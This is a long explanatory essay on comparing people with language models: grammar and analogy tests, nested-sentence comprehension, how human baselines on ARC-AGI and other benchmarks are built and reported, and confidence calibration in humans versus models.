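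The advantage of using probabilities over asking models directly may also be fading. Lappin describes a 2026 study by Jang and colleagues in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded, including some that machine translation had made awkward. InternVL3-8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with people's, compared with 0.72 for its probabilities. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.84 and 0.79. Only LLaVA-1.5 did badly when asked, at 0.39, although its probabilities matched human ratings well. Asking for a rating can therefore seriously hinder some models but not others, so researchers need to check each model instead of assuming that a poor answer hides a good ability.

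### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A dispute about analogies is harder to settle than the grammar dispute, where the obstacle was easy to separate from the ability. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that language models could match or beat average human performance on new analogy problems, some of them made of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places on.

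Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the letter problems with the alphabet in a different order. If the new alphabet begins H, T, B, Q, D, M, K, S, the same rule turns HTB into HTD and QDM into QDS. Someone who has grasped the rule should be able to apply it in any order, but someone who relies on familiar letter sequences will fail. The models' performance fell, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

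Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the scrambled version also tests counting, because moving two places along an unfamiliar alphabet requires keeping track of positions. People can do this easily with the alphabet in front of them, but the models could not do it reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. On this view, the models may have understood the analogy but miscounted the letters.

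The reply is plausible, but counting is harder to separate from this task than choosing a numeral is from grammar. A solver has to notice that B and D are two places apart to find the rule, so some counting is part of finding the analogy. Researchers could ask the model, outside any analogy, which letter comes two places after B in the new alphabet. If it answers such questions correctly and still fails the analogies, miscounting does not explain the failure. They could also print a number beside each letter, for people as well as for models. If the models then caught up with people, this would support Webb and colleagues, while a wide remaining gap would support Lewis and Mitchell.

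Letting a model run code is a less precise remedy, because the meaning of a success depends on what the code does. If the code only looks up a letter's position, it gives the model roughly what a person gets from glancing at the alphabet. But a program that tries hundreds of possible rules until one fits does much of the reasoning for the model. Writing such a program is also an achievement, but a different one from seeing the analogy, and people who took the test with pencil and paper would not be a fair comparison.

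### When help becomes coaching

The same worry applies to Lampinen's examples. A few examples can remove an unfair obstacle by showing the test-taker what the task is, but they can also coach by supplying the method. If the sentences all follow one pattern, the rule "the inner verb goes with the second noun" always gives the right answer, and someone could pick it up without any general grasp of nested clauses. Two examples probably didn't teach Chinchilla English agreement from nothing, but they could have pointed it towards a rule like this.

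The students could also have found the rule, and they had many more chances. The comparison is therefore still fair, but a high score is weaker evidence of a grasp of grammar for both the students and the model. Sentences that do not fit the rule would be a better test. Millière and Rathkopf report that Chinchilla also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people. This counts in the model's favour to the extent that the examples did not show the deeper pattern.

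Another check is to change the words, as Gulordava and colleagues (2018) did in an experiment Millière describes. They replaced the content words of sentences with random ones of the same grammatical form, producing grammatical nonsense like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The networks they tested, an older type than transformers, lost only a little accuracy on agreement, so they could not have been relying mainly on which words usually go together.

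A model's failures are stronger evidence that it lacks the competence if they persist when researchers vary the wording, the examples and the time allowed, while people given the same help succeed. The evidence is stronger still if the model's errors match those a simpler strategy would produce.

The best evidence comes from inside the network, and the 2020 LSTM study supplied some. Lakretz and colleagues took an existing network that had learned from Italian text, trained 19 more like it, and switched off the units in all 20 one at a time. On average, removing two of the 1,300 units was enough to reduce agreement with a plural subject to chance when a singular noun came in between. Because so few units carried the information over a distance, the network seemed able to hold only one subject's number at a time. The team therefore predicted that it would handle the outer verb of a long nested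 sentence and fail on the inner one, and it did. Here a missing capacity explains the failure, and better instructions would be unlikely to supply it. The same team had no such account of the mechanism for the 2022 transformers, only the errors, which largely went away when Lampinen added examples.

### The same questions for people and newer models

GPT-2, GPT-3 and Chinchilla are now of historical interest, and later studies compare people and models more directly. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models the same comprehension questions about seven kinds of sentence that psychologists know are hard for people. Each participant read one test sentence and answered one question about it, so nobody could improve with practice. The models were given worked examples,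 but none with the difficult structures, so the examples did not coach them on what was being tested.

| Sentence | Question | Correct answer | People correct on this type | GPT-5 correct on this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32.3% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 36.9% | 100% |
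| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28.0% | 83% |
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13.3% | 32% |

Across all seven types, people averaged 28.3%, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6% at low reasoning effort and 88.9% at high. If failing on nested clauses showed a lack of grammar, these results would be much stronger evidence that people lack grammar than that GPT-5 does.

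However, the people worked under tighter limits than the models. Each word appeared for 400 milliseconds and then vanished, and an answer that took longer than five seconds counted as wrong. The models had the whole sentence throughout. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models do well on nested sentences because they have a larger working memory, and a person reading the sentence on paper would presumably score higher than 32%. Firestone advises giving the machine human limits, but a study could also do the reverse here and let people reread. Until one does, the scores compare people and models under different conditions.

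The deer sentence is a garden-path sentence, which leads readers to an interpretation they later have to abandon, in this case that the man hunted the deer. But people also answered only 19.1% of questions correctly about easy versions such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", where the grammar isn't misleading. They probably inferred that the man was hunting the deer, which is a natural assumption but counts as a wrong answer. GPT-5's 32% may partly reflect the same sensible inference. Even under the same conditions, low scores for both people and a model can be due more to the question than to the abilities of either.

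Models and people nonetheless came closest on garden-path sentences. In an earlier study by the same team, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), the best model tested, o1-preview, reached only 78% on sentences like the one about the deer. In the larger study, the seven types' order of difficulty for models also moved closer to the human order as model size increased, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for o4-mini. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that these sentences are hard because they require discarding a wrong reading, which a large memory doesn't help with.

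Matched conditions do not always favour the model. Lappin reports a 2026 experiment in which Ilinykh and colleagues gave five models the same instructions that people had received for writing a story about a sequence of film images. On a combined score for coherence, the human stories averaged 0.50 and the models' between 0.32 and 0.45. The researchers then wrote a longer prompt that directed attention to each image, and gave it to the models and a new group of people. People still scored higher, with 0.48 against 0.46 for the best model, so the gap did not depend entirely on the first set of instructions. These results do not establish whether the score captures what readers mean by a coherent story.

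Altered problems are the most direct test of whether a model follows a sentence's structure or guesses from what usually happens. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) paired plausible nested sentences, like "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with absurd ones that had the same syntax, such as one in which mailmen seat waiters. They nested up to six clauses and tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as reasoning versions of all three.

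Without extended reasoning, the models' accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. The plausibility of the sentence made little difference with one or two clauses, but from three onwards the models did better on plausible sentences, and the advantage grew with depth to more than nine percentage points on average. One would expect this pattern if the models fell back on general knowledge as they lost track of the syntax. Reasoning improved the scores, but Madhusudan and colleagues still found the models choosing the plausible answer over the one the sentence gave.

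The models probably lost some marks for reasons unrelated to nesting. The questions included "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?", to which the expected answer was sometimes "none", and a score of 80% on the simplest sentences suggests that such wording lowered the models' scores. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) found that the older GPT-4 stayed highly accurate with three or four levels of nesting when given five examples, a detail specified in Hardt's poster on the study. But odd wording cannot easily explain why absurd sentences became harder than plausible ones as the nesting deepened, because both kinds came with the same questions.

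The human data for this test come from a small pilot by Madhusudan and colleagues, with 24 volunteers and eight sentences, none with more than four nested clauses. Plausibility helped the volunteers at some depths and hurt them at others, but each depth had only one sentence of each kind, so a single odd sentence could produce that result. People do use plausibility to guess at meaning. Most people who read "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" took it as sound medical advice, although it literally means the opposite. A critic who treats such guessing as proof that a model has no grammar would have to conclude the same about these people. The models' growing advantage on plausible sentences may still reflect a real difference between them and people, but establishing that would take many more readers and many more sentences at each depth.

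## Who the humans are in a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the test given to the system. Madhusudan and colleagues tested 24 volunteers, too few to settle how people read nested sentences, but they reported the number. Other comparisons give a single "human" score that may come from a thousand online workers, 16 graduates or one annotator. If a paper doesn't state the group, readers cannot tell whether a system has outperformed experts, typical adults or people who were in a hurry.

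The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good case because several teams have tested people on them and published the details. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first set in 2019 to measure how well a person or machine copes with unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver works out the rule and draws the second grid for a new example. The puzzles require no language and only basic knowledge, such as counting and simple geometry.

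### Two human scores for the same puzzles

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that early claims about human performance on the private puzzles relied on two people, who scored 97% and 98%. LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested a much larger group on the public puzzles in *H-ARC* (2024). For the harder half, 400 "evaluation" puzzles, they recruited 946 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. Each person received $10 for five randomly chosen puzzles, with a possible $1 bonus. Participants had no time limit and up to three attempts at each puzzle, and learned after each attempt whether it was right. About ten people tried each puzzle.

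On average, people solved 47.8% of the evaluation puzzles at the first attempt, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. But in the same set of answers, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person within three attempts.

LeGris and colleagues compared these results with a system that drew about 8,000 candidate programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o and submitted the most promising. Within two attempts, the system solved 42.0% of the puzzles and the average person solved 60.2%. The pooled human score, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one person solved it within two attempts, was 97.8%. The system was 18 points behind the average person and 56 points behind the pooled score, but a system that scored 80% would be 20 points ahead of the average person and 18 points behind the pooled score.

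Pooling raises a score very quickly. Suppose ten people try each puzzle independently, and each has a 35% chance of solving it. The chance that all ten fail is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%, so at least one person solves nearly 99% of the puzzles. No individual in the study scored 98.8% on the evaluation set, because nobody tried more than five of its puzzles.

LeGris and colleagues defend the pooled figure as a measure of human competence, meaning whether any person can solve the puzzle in principle. They point out that the average depends on the pay, the time pressure and who signs up. The pooled figure is good evidence that an ordinary person can solve nearly every puzzle, which test designers need to know, but it is poor evidence about any one person's competence, because someone who solved one puzzle may have been unable to solve the next. Comparing the pooled figure with a single model's score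 compares the best of ten test-takers with one. A fair comparison would pool the answers of ten models too.

### What "100% solvable" means on the newer versions

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, used pooled human results to decide which puzzles to include. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room and paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. A puzzle qualified only if at least two people had solved it, or a part of it, within two attempts. All the puzzles in the benchmark therefore count as solvable by humans. Individual attempts succeeded 62% of the time on all the puzzles tested and 66% of the time on those kept. The average is 75% if each puzzle, rather than each attempt, is given equal weight.

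Requiring at least two people to solve each puzzle still lets very hard puzzles through. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, and ten people try it, at least two will succeed about 26% of the time.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, argues that even these averages are too high for the 120 puzzles behind the public leaderboard. Nine or ten people tried each puzzle and an average of about 4.8 solved it, so the typical success rate was 53% or lower. The leaderboard still listed the human score as 100%. For the first version of the benchmark it had listed 98%, one person's actual score, so the comparison class changed from an individual to a pool while the label stayed the same. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, more than 30 points above the post's estimate for an average participant and 15 points below the listed human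 score.

The post offers several reasons why so many people failed. Some puzzles may have been very hard, and others may have had more than one reasonable answer. People could also earn more in 90 minutes by skipping difficult puzzles to look for easy ones. The author predicted that no system would ever score above 95%, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. If many of the puzzles had several equally good answers, a system with two guesses could hardly have found the intended one so often, unless it had learned the designers' preferences from similar puzzles.

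The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, writes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that recent models have probably trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3's reasoning, which used the benchmark's colour numbering although the prompt didn't mention it. The human participants had only a short tutorial, so any advantage from practice favoured the models, unlike in the first grammar comparison, where it favoured the people.

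The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation tested about ten members of the public in San Francisco on each game and gave each person one attempt of up to 30 minutes. It kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. Its paper then reported that humans can solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

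The two percentages measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished. The model's score also depends on how many actions it used. For each level, the scoring formula divides the human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. This difference mattered little in March, when models were making almost no progress, but it affects what a high score means.

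The human action count for a level comes only from people who completed it. ARC Prize takes the median of their counts, or the higher of the two middle counts when the number of people is even. If eight of ten people give up, only the other two set the standard. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed the rule so that a lucky run would matter less.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game all ten players finished, in another only two of twelve did, and in 15 of the 25 games fewer than half did. The benchmark's formula gives later levels more weight, so someone who stops after three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40%. Many of the people whose attempts showed the benchmark to be "100% solvable"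 would therefore have scored far below 100% on it.

| Version | People tested | Average individual success | Pooled human score | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Online workers, up to three attempts | 64.2% | 98.8%, at least one person | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Paid participants in a conference room | 66% | 100%, at least two people | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public in San Francisco, one attempt | 42% | 100%, at least two people | 100% |

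The rows are only roughly comparable, because the human averages for the first and third versions come from public puzzles and games, while GPT-6.2 was tested on private ones. Still, GPT-6.2 outscores the average participant by about 30 points or more on every version. On the newest version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are close behind it, at 99.1% and 97.7%.

Test conditions still matter at this level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. People do not lose their train of thought after every move, so the second condition is closer to how they play in this respect. With its reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of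 levels. Counting the people who gave up would increase its lead.

### What published baselines leave out

Critics can examine the ARC-AGI figures closely because the organisers published so much, but for other human baselines there is often nothing to examine. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) looked at the sources behind some well-known claims that machines had outperformed people on language and image tasks. Some did not report how many people took the test, how the researchers had found them or how much their scores varied. One study that claimed better-than-human image classification used a single human annotator.

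Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines more systematically in 2025 and found that such problems were common. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones as small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues also criticised claims that a model is "above human average" that don't state how expert the humans were.

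A small sample alone can make a baseline nearly useless. If six of ten people pass a test, the true pass rate in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 600 passes out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 57% to 63%. But a large sample doesn't correct for recruiting the wrong people. Testing a thousand graduates would give a very precise estimate for graduates, which may not hold for people in general.

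Recruitment can differ even between results in the same paper. *VISTA* (2026), a study of a system that plays visual games, uses human scores from three benchmarks. The scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from members of the public. The second benchmark uses the median player among 106 people recruited online, and the third uses 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Comparing the system's lead over "humans" across the three therefore also means comparing different groups of people.

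Effort is harder to check than education. An online participant may be watching television, and someone paid by the session has little reason to struggle with a hard problem. Cowley and colleagues recommend including a few questions with obvious answers to identify inattentive participants, and running a pilot to check whether the instructions make sense. ARC-AGI-3 excluded sessions in which people clicked quickly through the games. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but it also removes some low scores, while a model's careless answers normally stay in its average.

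Dropouts cause similar uncertainty. In the H-ARC study, 242 of the 946 people on the evaluation set did not finish. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average of 64.2% would have been 55.9% if these people had failed every remaining puzzle, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Neither extreme is likely, but reporting both shows readers how much the missing answers could change the average.

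For dangerous abilities, the relevant comparison group is usually experts, and leaving them out can hide a risk. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. If a developer uses a human baseline, its report must at least give the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators recruited them and name likely sources of bias, such as drawing all the experts from one laboratory. The report should also give the human scores, any differences between the human test and the model's, and how the evaluators got participants to perform at their best. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison.

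*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks reports from three developers, published in spring 2025, against this standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with a specialist. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

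In one of those six comparisons, a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, the experts had to find every correct option, while the model had to choose only one. The choice of format can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier format, but on the harder one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An expert baseline therefore helps readers judge a risk only if they know which version of the test the experts took.

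### Two proposals for a wider baseline

Careful recruitment may matter even for puzzles that need little knowledge. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and their occupation, technical experience or self-reported skill at puzzles. But they tested only people who were willing and able to spend 90 minutes at a computer in a conference room, so the result doesn't show how other people would have done.

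Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a broader group. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, divides thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and calls for a range of unpublished tasks for each. The human sample should be large and demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). These people would take the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Evaluators would then calculate what percentage of them the system outperforms on each faculty.

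This would be much better than using 16 graduates or people who answer an online advertisement. Requiring equal conditions would also prevent several of the problems in the grammar studies. Burnell and colleagues justify the education requirement by noting that real-world tasks often depend on knowledge that people develop through schooling. That is a good reason for some purposes, but the results then describe only educated adults. A system at the 50th percentile of this sample would probably rank higher among all adults, at least on tasks that schooling helps with. The sample also excludes children.

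The proposal also leaves open which country or countries the sample should represent and which language the test should be in. A vocabulary question may be easy in one language and hard in another, and the right answer to a question about a story of everyday manners can vary between cultures. Identical conditions can also be unfair to some participants. A blind person who reasons very well may still fail a puzzle printed in colours, and a strict time limit may measure an older person's typing speed. Such auxiliary factors can hide ability in people as easily as in models.

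Romero and colleagues want to compare AI systems with the world's population. Nobody can test a representative sample of that population on every benchmark, so they start from existing results, such as international school tests, an open set of reasoning questions and a large British health study. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Language models also estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly, based on the original sample's success rate and a description of who was in it.

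The method converts the share of people who would succeed, *p*, into a difficulty level, −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where *B* is the factor by which this share falls from one level to the next. With *B* set to 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2. A system that can answer questions up to level 2 but no higher would have an ability that about one person in a hundred shares. This would make results from different benchmarks comparable, even for benchmarks that no human has taken.

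The original rating scale used a factor of 10 for every ability, but Romero and colleagues found that the factor varied widely. It was about 32 for the volume of material a question involves, about 5 for knowledge, and close to 1 for comprehension. This means that questions rated more difficult on comprehension were hardly any harder for people, so the present scale gives little information about how systems compare with people on that ability.

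The estimates for the world are also much less certain than the formula suggests. Romero and colleagues tested their method by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asking them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On the reasoning questions, the predictions were off by only three or four percentage points on average. On international mathematics and science tests for schoolchildren, the error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the real results. The subgroups' unadjusted scores had a correlation of about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the predictions worse in that case.

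Even the successful predictions were about people who had taken the test. No comparable check exists for people who never appear in such data, such as adults who left school at ten or who can't read any of the languages in which researchers publish. The method includes these people only through a language model's guesses, which the model is told to adjust for age, access to education, forgetting, health, cognitive decline and language. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models have Western and English-speaking biases, and that errors increased with cultural distance. If the text a model learned from exaggerates what ordinary people can do, the scale may build Buckner's anthropofabulation into the human baseline. The method also leaves out questions with pictures, so it doesn't cover puzzles like ARC-AGI.

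The two proposals would work better together. Researchers could check the extrapolations against a real sample of the kind Burnell and colleagues describe, extended to people with less schooling and to several languages. They could also use the extrapolations to identify groups that might differ enough from the sample to be worth testing.

### How many people would fail

Whoever takes the test, averaging their scores discards information about how individuals differ. For example, two groups of 100 people could both average 64% on a set of 100 puzzles. In the first group, everyone might solve exactly 64 puzzles, while in the second, 64 people solve all of them and 36 solve none. A system that solves 70 puzzles would outperform everyone in the first group but only 36 people in the second.

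Real results fall between these extremes. On the H-ARC evaluation set, 33.8% of people solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance of solving each of five random puzzles, about 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Dropouts explain part of the difference, because someone who failed one puzzle and left counts as having solved none. The rest suggests that people differed considerably in ability, effort or both.

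The missing distribution matters most when someone treats a low score as proof that an ability is absent. Suppose a critic says that a system scoring 42% cannot reason abstractly. We then need to know how many people score 42% or less, which we can't work out from a human average of 60%. If one person in four does, the critic must either say the same of those people or explain why a low score means something different in a machine.

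Combining several averages can set a standard that hardly anyone meets. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". Half of all people are below the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be larger, but it could never exceed half and would probably be much smaller than that. By this rule, most people have significant cognitive weaknesses. That may be true, and a weakness can matter a great deal for a particular job, but a rule that most people fail is a poor definition of human-level ability.

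The same proposal's use of percentiles avoids some of this trouble, but researchers could also publish every participant's anonymized score on every task, alongside the range of scores a model gets across repeated runs. Readers could then see whether the same people fail throughout or different people fail on different tasks, and whether results vary with age, language, disability or schooling. They could also choose the comparison class that fits their own question rather than accept the one in the headline. Each person would need to attempt enough tasks for their individual score to be reliable. Five puzzles each are enough to estimate an average across hundreds of people, but too few to reliably distinguish someone who would solve half of all the puzzles from someone who would solve three-quarters.

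## Confidence and accuracy in people and models

Two advisers who each answer 65% of questions correctly can differ greatly in how well they know which of their answers are shaky. Critics often say that language models are equally sure of all their answers and therefore lack self-knowledge. This criticism assumes that people mostly have a fair idea of which of their own answers are shaky, which psychologists have been testing for about half a century.

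### Measuring confidence

The simplest measure is overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Suppose someone answers twenty questions. They are 90% sure of ten answers and get seven right, and 60% sure of the other ten and get six right. Their average confidence is 75% and their accuracy is 65%, so they are overconfident by 10 percentage points.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this figure. If eight of the 60% answers had been right instead of six, overconfidence would be zero, although neither confidence level would match the results. Researchers therefore also use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps without regard to their direction:

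ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *n*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here *n* is the total number of answers and *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number in bin *b*. In the original example, the error is ½ × |0.70 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10. The error can change with the choice of bins, so some studies instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

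Overconfidence and ECE both concern calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes this from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A common measure of sensitivity, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

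| Twenty answers | Overconfidence | ECE (bins ten points wide) | Sensitivity (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90% (seven right), ten at 60% (six right) | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Ten at 90% (seven right), ten at 60% (eight right) | 0 points | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Twenty at 65% (thirteen right) | 0 points | 0 | 0.50 |
| Thirteen at 99% (all right), seven at 95% (all wrong) | 33 points | 0.33 | 1.00 |

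Someone who says 65% every time and is right 65% of the time is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which answers to check. The person in the last row is badly overconfident, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could find every mistake.

### The human record

Decades of research have found that people tend to be too sure of themselves. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described how people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists now call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and argue that the simplest explanation is a statistical artifact.

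Suppose people are right 90% of the time on an easy test and 50% of the time on a hard one. They sense the difference only roughly, so their confidence changes half as much as their accuracy, from 80% on the easy test to 60% on the hard one. They are therefore underconfident by 10 points on the easy test and overconfident by 10 points on the hard one, even though they have no general tendency to overrate themselves. Any noisy estimate of one's own accuracy will produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence of vanity or wishful thinking.

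It also means that an experimenter who uses only the hard test will report overconfidence, while one who uses only the easy test will report underconfidence. But this artifact doesn't explain all overconfidence. Michael and colleagues point out that anyone with incomplete knowledge will sometimes be wrong for reasons they had no way of suspecting, which pushes confidence above accuracy. Psychologists also distinguish between people thinking they are better than others, thinking they did better than they really did, and being too certain that they know the truth. A question like "How sure are you that this answer is correct?" can't separate the last two.

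### The same questions for people and models

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared people with five models on yes/no questions. They built the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, so that the questions were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. The models answered 10,000 questions, and 545 paid online participants each answered ten from a checked subset of 2,000. Both models and participants gave a probability that each of their answers was right. The results below are for the subset.

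| | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| GPT-o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 62% | 85% | 24 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 62% | 95% | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points |

Across all 10,000 questions, the models' overconfidence ranged from about 20 to 60 points. GPT-3.5 was less accurate than a coin toss, so it must have been making some systematic error, and we can infer little about the other models from its 60 points. But GPT-4o was about as accurate as people and still far more overconfident.

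People and models were about equally accurate when fully confident. People were right 81% of the time, and the estimates for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and GPT-o1 were between 80% and 86%. They differed more at lower confidence. People rated about a third of their answers as a 50:50 guess and got 54% of those right. The models rarely reported confidence far below 90%, and their accuracy fell steeply when they did. A 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 5 points for people and 26 for GPT-4o.

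Sun and colleagues see this as an extreme case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which those who know least overrate themselves most. But the models could also be expressing real differences in certainty within a small part of the scale, like the person in the last row of the first table. People's confidence accounted for about 5% of the variation in whether an answer was right, by a rough calculation from the published figures, and GPT-4o's accounted for 7%, according to the study. People were much better calibrated, but their confidence was probably no better a guide to which answers were wrong.

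The conditions also favoured people in one respect. Participants had to pass a comprehension test, and then earned a bonus under a scheme that made reporting their true confidence the best strategy. The models were only told to estimate the probability. Sun and colleagues also excluded 43 people who gave ratings below 50% on at least half of their questions, because such ratings make little sense when there are only two answers. Including them would reduce the gap between people's confidence and accuracy from 4 points to about 1, so the exclusion did not make people look better.

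### Estimates before and after a task

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues found a much smaller difference between people and models. They ran five studies over about two years with successive versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini (originally Bard), and added two Claude models for the last two studies.

In the first study, 502 people predicted the results of American football games. They got 60.6% right and expected 58.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and expected 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% and expected 65.7%. In the second study, 106 people picked the winners of nine Oscars. They got 3.65 right on average and expected 4.29. ChatGPT got 5.20 and expected 5.83, and Gemini got 6.13 and expected 6.13.

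In the other studies, people and models estimated their scores both before and after the task. The first task was to name what 20 rough sketches showed. People predicted they would get 13.1 right, got 12.4, and afterwards lowered their estimate to 12.9. ChatGPT made a similar prediction and did equally well, but afterwards raised its estimate to 16.1. Gemini predicted 10, recognised fewer than one sketch on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

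In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Bittel reports that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations". This fairly describes the drawing task, but the two trivia studies do not support it. The table gives the average distance between estimated and actual scores, first for estimates made before the task and then for those made after it.

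| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | 2.95, then 2.36 | 1.47, then 3.67 | 9.10, then 13.47 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 22 general trivia questions | 3.51, then 3.72 | 3.39, then 3.42 | 4.94, then 6.65 | 2.15, then 1.44 | 2.50, then 2.07 |
| 30 questions about one university | 4.84, then 4.28 | 6.39, then 6.62 | 1.57, then 3.58 | 1.08, then 1.50 | 3.98, then 3.64 |

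On general trivia, people revised their estimates in the wrong direction. They predicted 11.2 correct answers, got 11.5, and afterwards estimated 9.7, which is below the score expected from tossing a coin. Both Claude models improved their estimates on the same task. On the questions about a university, people's estimates improved slightly, possibly by chance, while Haiku's improved and Sonnet's got worse. ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates never improved, so the drawing result may reflect those two products more than models in general.

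Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use cues from how a task felt, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models lack such cues. This would explain the sketch results, since people can usually tell whether they have recognised a drawing. It would also fit the trivia results if the cues are useless for questions like how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in a season, where every answer feels like a guess.

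### Why the studies disagree

Sun and colleagues' models were highly overconfident, but ChatGPT's football predictions were almost perfectly calibrated. The difficulty of the questions partly explains this difference. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from law school admission tests, but most were underconfident on easy science questions.

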